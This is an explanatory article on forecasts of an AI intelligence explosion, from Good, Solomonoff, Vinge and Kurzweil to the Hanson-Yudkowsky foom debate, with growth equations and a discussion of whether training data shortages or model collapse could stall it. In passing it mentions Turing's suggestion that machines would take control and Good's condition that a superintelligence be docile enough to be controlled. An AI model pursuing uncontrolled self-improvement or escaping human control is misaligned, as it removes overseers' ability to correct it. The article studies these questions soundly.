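# Forecasts of an AI intelligence explosion and the limits set by training data

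## What an intelligence explosion is, and why data might stop one

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which progress in artificial intelligence keeps accelerating because better AI systems do more of the research that produces still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted dates for a broader version of it. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers urged governments to prepare for such an event. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among them, and notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. Sceptics expect this feedback loop to stall, partly because AI systems learn from data, which may run short or decline in quality.

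A trained AI model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the policy research institute GovAI summarizes the September paper's explanation of how this could speed up AI progress. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI, the most capable systems. If AI could do their jobs, copies running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more workers. Those copies would help build a better successor, which would enlarge the effective workforce again. On this account, years of AI progress could happen in months or less.

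Many writers call the process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The term doesn't specify how much people still contribute. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies it to everything from cases where humans do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. A company could therefore correctly report recursive self-improvement while its human staff still made nearly every decision.

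### Fast, accelerating and self-sustaining progress

People who predict an intelligence explosion may mean any of three things, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

Progress can be fast without speeding up. Ord imagines AI helping human researchers follow the same path they would have taken alone, but ten times faster. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, but the shape of the curve would not change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a similar speedup across technology generally, perhaps a century of progress in a decade, once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. They expect this even if AI never improves its own software in a feedback loop and the supply of computing power stops growing.

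Accelerating progress is a stronger claim, because the rate of progress has to rise. This can happen without AI. If a company hires more researchers and buys more computers every year, its progress may well accelerate until it runs out of money or people to hire.

Calling this an "explosion" makes the stronger claim that the acceleration sustains itself, with each round of improvement driving the next. For that to happen, the feedback has to overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to need more research than the last. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) states that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns: advances in one field of research help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research.

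Much of AI research can be automated without meeting that condition. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group. It describes a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but the results are too meagre to drive the next round, and capabilities level off early. In another scenario, progress follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up some parts of a process leaves its overall speed limited by the rest. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual pace, the work would still take a tenth of the original time, however good the AI became. In a further variant, human researchers keep discovering that progress needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make, so research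 may move very fast with people still central to it.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 12 months is 2 after one year, 4 after two and 16 after four. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the first four take 45 months in total (24 + 12 + 6 + 3), and the total never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings follow.

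| Month | Doubling every 12 months | Doublings of 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 36 | 8 | 4 |
| 42 | 11.3 | 8 |
| 45 | 13.5 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 14.7 | 32 |

The hyperbolic curve stays below the exponential one for the first 44 months, then far exceeds it within weeks. Anyone who compared only their levels in month 36 would wrongly expect the exponential curve to stay ahead.

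This series comes from a model published in 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. Computing speeds had been doubling at a steady pace. If AI could supply all the labour needed to keep that going, each doubling of chip speed would also double the speed of the digital researchers, who would then need half the time for the next doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, so computing speed in the model becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

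If A is AI capability and t is time in months, exponential growth follows dA/dt = kA, so capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level. Hyperbolic growth follows dA/dt = kAᵖ, with p greater than 1. The right-hand column of the table shows the case p = 2, where A = 48/(48 − t). At month 48 the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, a word that futurists use more loosely. With a smaller p, growth accelerates more slowly. If p = 1.5 and the first doubling still takes 24 months, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the singularity arrives after about 82 months.

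A rising growth rate does not by itself make growth hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e raised to the power 0.05t², which eventually outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord explains this using the generation time, his term for the time it takes to go once around the loop. If the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum, only a limited number of loops can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A true singularity requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero.

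Ord thinks this very unlikely. An AI agent can redesign the software wrapped around it in seconds, but developing a better way to train a model takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He finds it plausible instead that growth will start at a human pace, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into steady exponential growth at machine pace, and finally plateau. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects real infinities. The dispute is over how much growth will occur before something limits it, and he lists training data among the possible limits.

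### How developers build a language model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from data during training. A model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. It handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless.

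In pretraining, the first stage of training, the training program gives the model a passage from a huge collection of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument, along with the errors in the text, because all of these help it predict the next token.

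A pretrained model continues text. To make it do what users want, developers usually train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters or from a second model that imitates them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer. For example, the model might write fifty solutions to 17 × 24, and only those that end in 408 earn a reward. For computer code, the program can run tests that the code has to pass.

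Pretraining needs existing text, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check, and the model generates the attempts itself. Ord credits much of AI's recent progress to this kind of training and warns that performance may plateau in fields where answers can't be checked this way. A developer could therefore run low on text but still have plenty of checkable problems, or the reverse.

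Building a better model takes four inputs: compute, algorithms, data and researchers. Compute is the amount of calculation, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Algorithms are the methods of training and running the model, and a better method gets the same result from less compute or less data. Data is the text, problems and other material the model learns from. Researchers devise the methods, run the experiments and assemble the data. Toner and colleagues count data collection as part of AI research and development, alongside work on algorithms, training procedures and hardware.

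Automation directly multiplies the number of researchers. It affects the other inputs only through what those researchers can do to improve or expand them, which varies a lot by input. A million AI researchers might rewrite an algorithm in an afternoon, but they could not build a chip factory that quickly, and they could not make people write more books.

### What makes training data good

The number of tokens in a text dataset is a poor measure of its value for training. Accuracy matters because a model trained on a wrong drug dose will tend to repeat it. Variety matters because a model trained only on common cases must extrapolate to rare ones. Duplicates waste compute, since the web holds thousands of copies of the same press releases and licence notices, and a model learns almost nothing from the thousandth copy. The text should also be relevant to the skill the developer wants, since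 even an error-free archive of recipes will do little to improve a model's ability to prove theorems.

These qualities can conflict. A filter that keeps only polished, well-sourced prose may improve accuracy but remove dialects, writing about obscure hobbies, and the unfinished reasoning people post when stuck on a problem. A single score cannot measure whether data is good unless it is clear what the data is for.

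The relevance of the available data also affects how far an explosion would spread. Toner and colleagues discuss "last-mile" data, the large volumes of task-specific material that a model may need before it performs well at a particular real-world job. AI companies are well placed to collect such data on AI research, because they do that research themselves, but much less so for other industries. They could conceivably automate their own research completely and still lack the data to make the resulting systems useful elsewhere. The size of this problem depends heavily on sample efficiency, meaning how well a system learns a new task from limited data. Ord adds that existing training data lacks a lot of information that people cannot easily put into words, or that depends on context. A very intelligent system might still lack some skills because it had nothing to learn them from.

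### Running out and going bad

An intelligence explosion is far from certain, according to the September paper. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that the paper's list of possible obstacles includes limited computing power, work that resists automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. *Un informe analiza los riesgos*, Diario TI's Spanish-language report on the same paper, also mentions limits on data, which can refer to two quite different worries.

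The shortage objection is that good text will run out and progress will slow. Larger models need more text to make full use of their size, and AI companies do not control how fast people write it. Even a large reserve can run out quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers use one eighth of all good text and double their use every year. They would be using all of it after three years, and finding as much text again would give them only one more year. An accelerating loop would reach the limit sooner if its need for text grew with its speed.

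People who expect an explosion can answer that the feedback loop would itself produce some of the data it needs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists data, along with algorithms, among the things that AI would improve in a software feedback loop. AI systems could clean up old text, write new problems for reinforcement learning, or find methods that learn more from each token. This answer works only if those substitutes can grow as fast as the loop needs them to. A lack of data problems so far would be weak evidence that they can, because, as Toner and colleagues observe of bottlenecks in general, one that has not yet started to limit progress looks the same as one that does not exist.

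The contamination objection is that AI-written text degrades the supply of training data, creating a feedback loop that makes each generation of models worse, rather than better as in an intelligence explosion. People publish what models write, and developers collect it along with everything else on the web. The next model then learns its predecessor's mistakes and any tendency to favour the common over the rare, and its own output goes back onto the web. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy and variety model collapse.

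A shortage of training data slows progress or caps it, but developers keep the gains they have already made. Contamination, in its strong form, makes a new model worse than an older one built in the same way from cleaner text. That is harder to bring about, because the contaminated text has to crowd out the good text or be mistaken for it, and developers have to keep using it after the results disappoint. Developers also keep their old models and text collections, so a company whose latest model turned out worse could go on selling the previous one, and its customers would see progress stop rather than reverse.

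The two objections conflict over synthetic data, which is training data that a model produces. People who worry about a shortage of human writing see it as the obvious substitute, but it is also the source of the contamination that others worry about. Which view is right may depend on whether anything checks the text before a model trains on it.

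## The first forecasts, from Good to Kurzweil

The early forecasters paid little attention to the supply of training data. From the 1950s to the 2000s, they mostly tried to predict when machines would match the human brain, usually by comparing computing power, and what those machines would do next. Two of them, Ray Solomonoff and Ray Kurzweil, wrote their reasoning as equations, so readers can see which assumptions produce an explosion.

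### Good's argument

I. J. Good published the best-known version of the intelligence explosion argument in 1965, but Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, dates Good's first description of it to 1959. Muehlhauser also identifies Alan Turing as a forerunner, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and eventually take control. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good's 1965 paper with setting out the basic argument.

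Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
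4. Those machines will be better designers still, so an "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a forecast, and step 3 follows from step 2 and the definition. Good thought step 4 was beyond question, but it needs an assumption he did not state. One round of improvement seems fairly safe to assume, because if people managed to design the first machine, a better designer should manage something better. But the definition doesn't fix the size of later improvements. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successor scores 150. If each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the scores go 175, 187.5, 193.75 and never reach 200, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one.

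Good also had to explain why anyone would build such a machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since there was an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to stop at the human level. But he thought it "fairly probable" that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. This guess was important because it puts superhuman machines only a small step beyond human-level ones.

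"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (Good, 1965) puts the chance of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century at better than even. That forecast was wrong, and it was bold even for its time, because Good (1962) had conceded that computer programs had not yet produced much original thought, though he expected better computers and programming techniques to speed up the work. He estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million.

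The missed date doesn't refute the argument, which concerns what would happen once such a machine existed. Several of Good's technical guesses have also held up. He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working in parallel and a strong command of language, that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement. He compared its training to teaching a child. He did not think knowledge was scarce. He estimated that a person could learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the 1960s could already store that many. He thought the hard part would be recalling the right ones.

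Good's most quoted claim is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Good gave no equation for his intelligence explosion, but Solomonoff (1985) gave one in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Toby Ord's retelling, the first doubling takes two years and the next takes one. Ord's version leaves out the money needed to buy the artificial researchers, which Solomonoff's own model includes.

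Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI computers. Then:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, spending adds artificial researchers, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that the human community on its own would double computing power per dollar every four years, as he believed it was already doing.

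Combining the two equations gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so for any positive level of spending, c becomes infinite at a finite time, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". This takes 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth delays the infinity point by about 17 years.

Most of the growth comes at the end. With R at 0.1, the artificial community takes about five years to equal the human one. The combined community reaches ten times its original size after about ten years and a hundred times after eleven, about six weeks before the infinity point.

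Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of one brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so that ten thousand such machines, enough to match the whole computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. With prices halving every four years, they would cost about $100 million after forty years. He began his calculation at that point, in 2025, with spending of $10 million a year, which puts the infinity point at around 2036.

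He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one turns up in science, it usually means the equations stop being valid somewhere before it. He claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even that required computing to keep getting cheaper through technologies nobody had yet discovered, and he admitted that this was a matter of faith based on past performance.

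The date also depended on software. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was developing a general theory of problem solving, which might take from 1 to 50 years. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several areas but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

The result depends mainly on the second equation's assumption that ten times as many researchers always produce progress at ten times the rate, however much progress they have already made. If researchers duplicate one another's work, or use up the easy improvements first, the c² term shrinks and the infinity point may disappear. In an afterthought to the paper, however, Solomonoff suggested that one large machine would achieve far more than the same computing power divided among separate researchers, because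 its parts could share all their information.

He treated text only as something that would speed up AI progress. One of his milestones was a computer that could read almost any English text and store what it learned in a form useful for solving problems. Since electronic databases around the world already held an enormous amount of information, he expected such a machine to improve very rapidly.

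### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he traced the word to a 1950s conversation in which John von Neumann remarked that ever faster technological progress seemed to be approaching a singularity, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essential event was the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, after which people could no longer predict events with their existing models.

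He wrote that he would be surprised if this event came before 2005 or after 2030. Because 2030 has not yet passed, his forecast, unlike Good's, could still come true.

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build an intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become closely linked with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended heavily on better hardware, and he based his date largely on hardware's steady progress over the previous few decades. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines of the day could be ten billion times too weak.

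Vernor Vinge argued for a runaway by analogy with evolution. Evolution solves problems by trying things out in the world, while people can try them out in their heads, thousands of times faster. He argued that a superhuman mind would be faster still, and could create even more intelligent minds in less and less time. The analogy makes rapid progress plausible, but it does not give a rate or show that each round would be quicker than the last.

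Vinge also argued that if the event was possible, nobody could prevent it. He thought every advance in automation brought such large economic and military advantages that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats Vinge's event as part of a much longer process. He claims that evolution, first biological and then technological, speeds up because each stage produces better tools for the next. His Singularity is a period of change so fast and profound that it breaks the continuity of human history. He expects people to merge with their machines during it, and unlike Vinge, he thinks it is possible to say something useful about life afterwards.

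The essay includes a small mathematical model of computing. V is computing power per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out the same model more clearly:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first line makes computing power, V, proportional to knowledge, W, and the second makes the growth of knowledge proportional to computing power. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially, as W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t). Since V is proportional to W, computing power grows exponentially too.

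Kurzweil assumes both proportionalities. He defends the first as conservative, because improvements such as a better circuit design and a better processor design multiply each other's effects. The second is more doubtful, because it means that doubling computing power always doubles the rate at which people and machines learn to build better computers, even after they have found the easiest improvements. If doubling computing power raised that rate by only about 41%, the equation would become dW/dt = kW^½, and knowledge would eventually grow roughly with the square of time. That is much slower than exponential growth, so Kurzweil's result depends on the second assumption.

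Kurzweil's historical data seemed to show more than exponential growth. By his reckoning, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. To explain this he added spending on computation, N, which he assumed grows exponentially itself:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂NW

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, so it rises in step with spending. If spending doubles every ten years and knowledge starts out doubling every two years, then knowledge will be doubling every year after a decade and every six months after two. The full solution is:

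W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(exp(c₄t) − 1)]

This is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The formula printed in the 2001 essay instead raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t. That amounts to an exponential of t², so the growth rate would rise only linearly. The 2005 version corrects the formula.

Kurzweil's own figures fit the spending term badly. If the doubling time fell from three years to one, the growth rate tripled, and in the model spending must have tripled too. But by 2005 he estimated the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year, far more than three times what the world spent on calculating machines in the early twentieth century. The model can match both trends only if each dollar of spending added much less to the growth rate over time, and it includes no such decline.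 Economists have since measured falling research productivity in many fields.

Double-exponential growth is extremely fast but never infinite. Kurzweil's 2005 appendix also considers hyperbolic growth, but he doubts it applies because matter and energy appear to be finite and the historical trends look double-exponential to him. His Singularity is therefore a metaphor, unlike the mathematical singularity that Solomonoff's equations produce.

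The model also has no point at which AI takes over research. Better computers always help engineers design the next ones, and the same equations cover the punched-card machines of 1890 and the supercomputers of 2050. Elsewhere in the essay, Kurzweil describes something closer to Good's explosion. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who would soon find ways to make themselves even more intelligent. The equations do not cover this scenario, so the historical data he fits them to cannot confirm it.

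### What his charts measure

Kurzweil's most famous chart plots 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, from electromechanical tabulators to personal computers. The vertical axis shows instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that the computation a dollar could buy had increased a trillion-fold over a century, with no visible effect from the Great Depression, the world wars or the Cold War.

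This chart shows the price of computing. A machine that does arithmetic a million times faster than an older one at the same price ranks far higher on the chart, even if arithmetic is all it can do. Kurzweil acknowledges in the 2001 essay that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, because the software matters too.

To get from price to dates, he estimated the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He then extended the price curve to see when various sums would buy that much:

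- around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain
- around 2037, one cent would buy it
- around 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion human brains.

He pointed out that large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power barely change these dates. If the brain needs ten times as much computing power as he thought, and the price of computing halves every year, the result comes a little over three years later. But this makes only the hardware dates robust. If nobody knows how to write the software, falling computer prices can't be used to predict when it will be written.

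In 2001 Kurzweil thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain. He expected robots the size of blood cells to scan working brains from the inside by about 2030. He described a second source that looks much more like modern pretraining. He predicted that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. After that, the machines would gather knowledge on their own from the web and the physical world. He did not ask how much literature there was or whether it would be enough.

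### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has kept the same two forecast dates for decades. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from people by exchanging text messages with both. In 2005 he predicted that the Singularity would occur in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on the University of Southern California's website, quotes stronger versions of both claims: that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

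Those two versions of the 2029 claim are quite different, because an AI could hold a convincing conversation by text and still be unable to run a laboratory or repair a boiler. The test's format also matters, because fooling a casual judge for five minutes is much easier than fooling an expert for hours. In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) describes the bet's rules as much more demanding than other interpretations of the test.

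In the same book Kurzweil argues that an AI able to pass the Turing test would already exceed the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide this to pass, since a correspondent who instantly solved any mathematical problem would obviously be a machine. Like Good, who made a similar guess about doubling the cost, Kurzweil expected very little time to pass between human-level and superhuman machines.

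The 2024 book keeps both dates. Kurzweil expects self-improving AI and maturing nanotechnology to unite people with their machines in the 2030s. By 2045, he expects brain connections to cloud computers to extend human minds "many millions-fold", though he repeats that the rate of change won't become infinite. He credits new algorithms and the emergence of "big data" with bringing AI breakthroughs sooner than experts expected.

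He was still describing AI as an extension of humanity in November 2026. Asked in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) whether people should merge their brains with AI, he said that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine. He called this a way of expanding who they are and said it would continue exponentially, but he gave no dates. Fortune also notes that he advises Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces, so he has a professional interest in the merger he predicts.

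### How the predictions have fared

Kurzweil has graded his own predictions and counted the great majority as correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave them much lower marks, particularly the predictions for 2019. Many of the predictions are open to interpretation. For example, a grader who asks whether computers could "understand" documents by 2019 must first decide what counts as understanding.

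His numerical predictions are easier to check. The 2001 essay gives a formula fitted to twentieth-century data, with S standing for calculations per second per $1,000:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing the 2024 book as it did in 2005. He also puts the increase since 1959 at about 1.6 trillion times. If both figures run to 2023, the last year on his chart, they imply the following average doubling times:

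| Period | Formula of 2001 | Figures in the 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 to 2005 | 18 months | 20 months |
| 2005 to 2023 | 12 months | 16 months |

By Kurzweil's own later figures, computing got cheaper at an accelerating rate, but the acceleration was weaker than he had predicted. Because the difference compounds, his formula implies a roughly 220,000-fold improvement between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times what he reports. Closing that gap would take almost six years at the pace he reports. That is a respectable result for an 18-year forecast, but it counts against the double exponential, the most distinctive part of his model.

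Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has gained support. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts collectively expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. The consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s or 2050s when he began drafting the book, but it matched his date by May 2022. It later moved as early as 2026, which he joked had put him in the slow camp. Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than the arrival of human-level AI would be, and it doesn't show that Kurzweil was right for the reasons he gave. The forecasters changed their minds after surprising advances in AI, including large language models. Developers pretrained those models on text, without the detailed brain scans that he had thought the most compelling route. His expectation that computers would read the world's literature was much closer to what happened.

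### S-curves and the choice of milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off as it approaches a limit. The standard equation is:

dW/dt = kW(1 − W/L)

L is the limit. Growth runs at 99% of the exponential rate when W is 1% of L, at 90% when W is 10% of L, and at 50% when W is half of L. With ordinary noise in the data, somebody who sees only the early part of an S-curve can't tell it from an exponential, and so can't tell how far away the limit is.

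Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. In the 2001 essay, he replies that a new technology takes over as the old one approaches its limit, so a chain of S-curves can add up to continuing exponential growth. He counts five such technologies in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This history supports his argument, as does the further fall in prices since 2001, but four successful transitions do not guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. In the 2024 book, he still places the physical limits of transistors in the future, so the next transition remains a prediction.

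Kurzweil also replies to the more general complaint that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits that colonize a new habitat. He argues that the growth of an evolutionary process depends on its own increasing order, which supplies better tools, and on the variety of its environment, which supplies new options, and that neither seems likely to run out this century. This argument is too general to settle whether a particular input will run out. Integrated circuits could replace individually wired transistors because they did the same job more cheaply, but a century of computer prices has no bearing on whether anything can replace human-written text in the same way.

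Modis also criticized how Kurzweil chose his milestones. Besides the charts of computing, Kurzweil relies on a longer history in which the major steps come closer and closer together. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands, and by 2001 major shifts were taking only a few years.

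Somebody has to decide what counts as a major step, and people remember recent events in more detail, so a list of milestones tends to cluster near the year its author compiled it. In 2001 the World Wide Web seemed an obvious choice. A medieval scholar might have listed several recent improvements in ploughs, mills and harnesses, which a modern author would fold into a single entry on agriculture. The chart of computing prices is less affected by this bias because the speed and cost of a machine are matters of record. It is much better evidence for acceleration than the history of life, though it covers only one technology.

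### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in 2011. They argued that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI by itself, because people would first need a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works. In their view, the more scientists learn about a system as complicated as the brain, the more specialized knowledge and elaborate theory they need to learn more. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow research on the brain even as computers got faster.

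Vinge had described a similar possibility in 1993 as one sign that the Singularity would not happen. In that future, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up".

Kurzweil replied to Allen and Greaves that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. He argued that the genome must specify this design but can hold only a limited amount of information, so most of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repeating the same patterns many times. This is a fair point about the instructions for growing a brain, but it is less convincing about an adult mind, which also contains what the person has learned since birth.

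Language models have since weakened the objection in a way that neither side emphasized, because developers built systems that write essays and pass bar exams without first working out how people do those things. Good had expected something like this in 1965, when he suggested that a neural network might learn the meanings of words through reinforcement, as a child does, before researchers had solved every problem about meaning. Experts have also misjudged how much understanding a task requires. Kurzweil recalls that in October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research and was at least two decades away. The following month, Google presented a system that could do it.

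Progress in AI could slow even if it doesn't depend on understanding the brain. Engineers improving a language model may also run into diminishing returns, and so may the AI systems that take over their work.

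## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Kurzweil extended trend lines and assumed that better computers would keep speeding up the design of their successors. From 2008 to 2024, people arguing about an intelligence explosion paid more attention to the research behind those trends and how much progress each extra researcher, human or artificial, would add. Economists had data on human researchers showing that steady progress usually takes more and more of them.

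### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts debating whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they called "foom". They debated again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects both exchanges.

Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of the rest. Its AI would improve its own thinking, use those improvements to find more, and perhaps go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or less. Hanson expected gradual change spread across many inventors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson compared AI with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each new technology helped people develop others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam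 engine to the railway. An AI project in such a world gets most of its tools and knowledge from outside, so it can't easily outgrow the economy around it.

The two men disagreed about how much of what it needs an AI could produce itself. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that a project gains a compounding lead over its rivals only if self-improvement is its fastest route to progress. If buying chips or copying others' discoveries would be faster, its rivals can do the same.

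Language models have since given each side some support. Several companies reached similar abilities within months of one another, using chips and methods that many others had developed, which is close to what Hanson described. But one general training method produced a very wide range of skills, and Yudkowsky has said that AI advanced much faster and earlier than the view he defended in 2008 implied. No AI has yet taken over the whole job of improving itself, so their main disagreement remains unresolved.

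### What reinvested thinking buys

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the disagreement more precise by identifying the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A developer puts computing power and algorithms into an AI, the AI does intellectual work, and some of that work produces faster computers or better algorithms. The return is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

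Small differences in this return have large effects. On the invented scale used earlier for Good's argument, a machine scoring 100 designs one scoring 150. If each later improvement is 90% as large as the one before, the scores never pass 600, but if each is 110% as large, they exceed 58,000 after fifty rounds.

Yudkowsky discussed historical evidence including human evolution and progress in computer chips and chess programs. People had drawn conflicting conclusions from all of it. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it assumed, so that everyone could see which past observations would refute it. He offered this as a list of open problems and did not claim to have measured the curve.

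The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), expressed the same problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the AI itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I, then the shape of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes as I rises:

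| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = cI² | Hyperbolic |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = cI | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to √I | dI/dt = c√I | Roughly the square of time |
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = c | A straight line |

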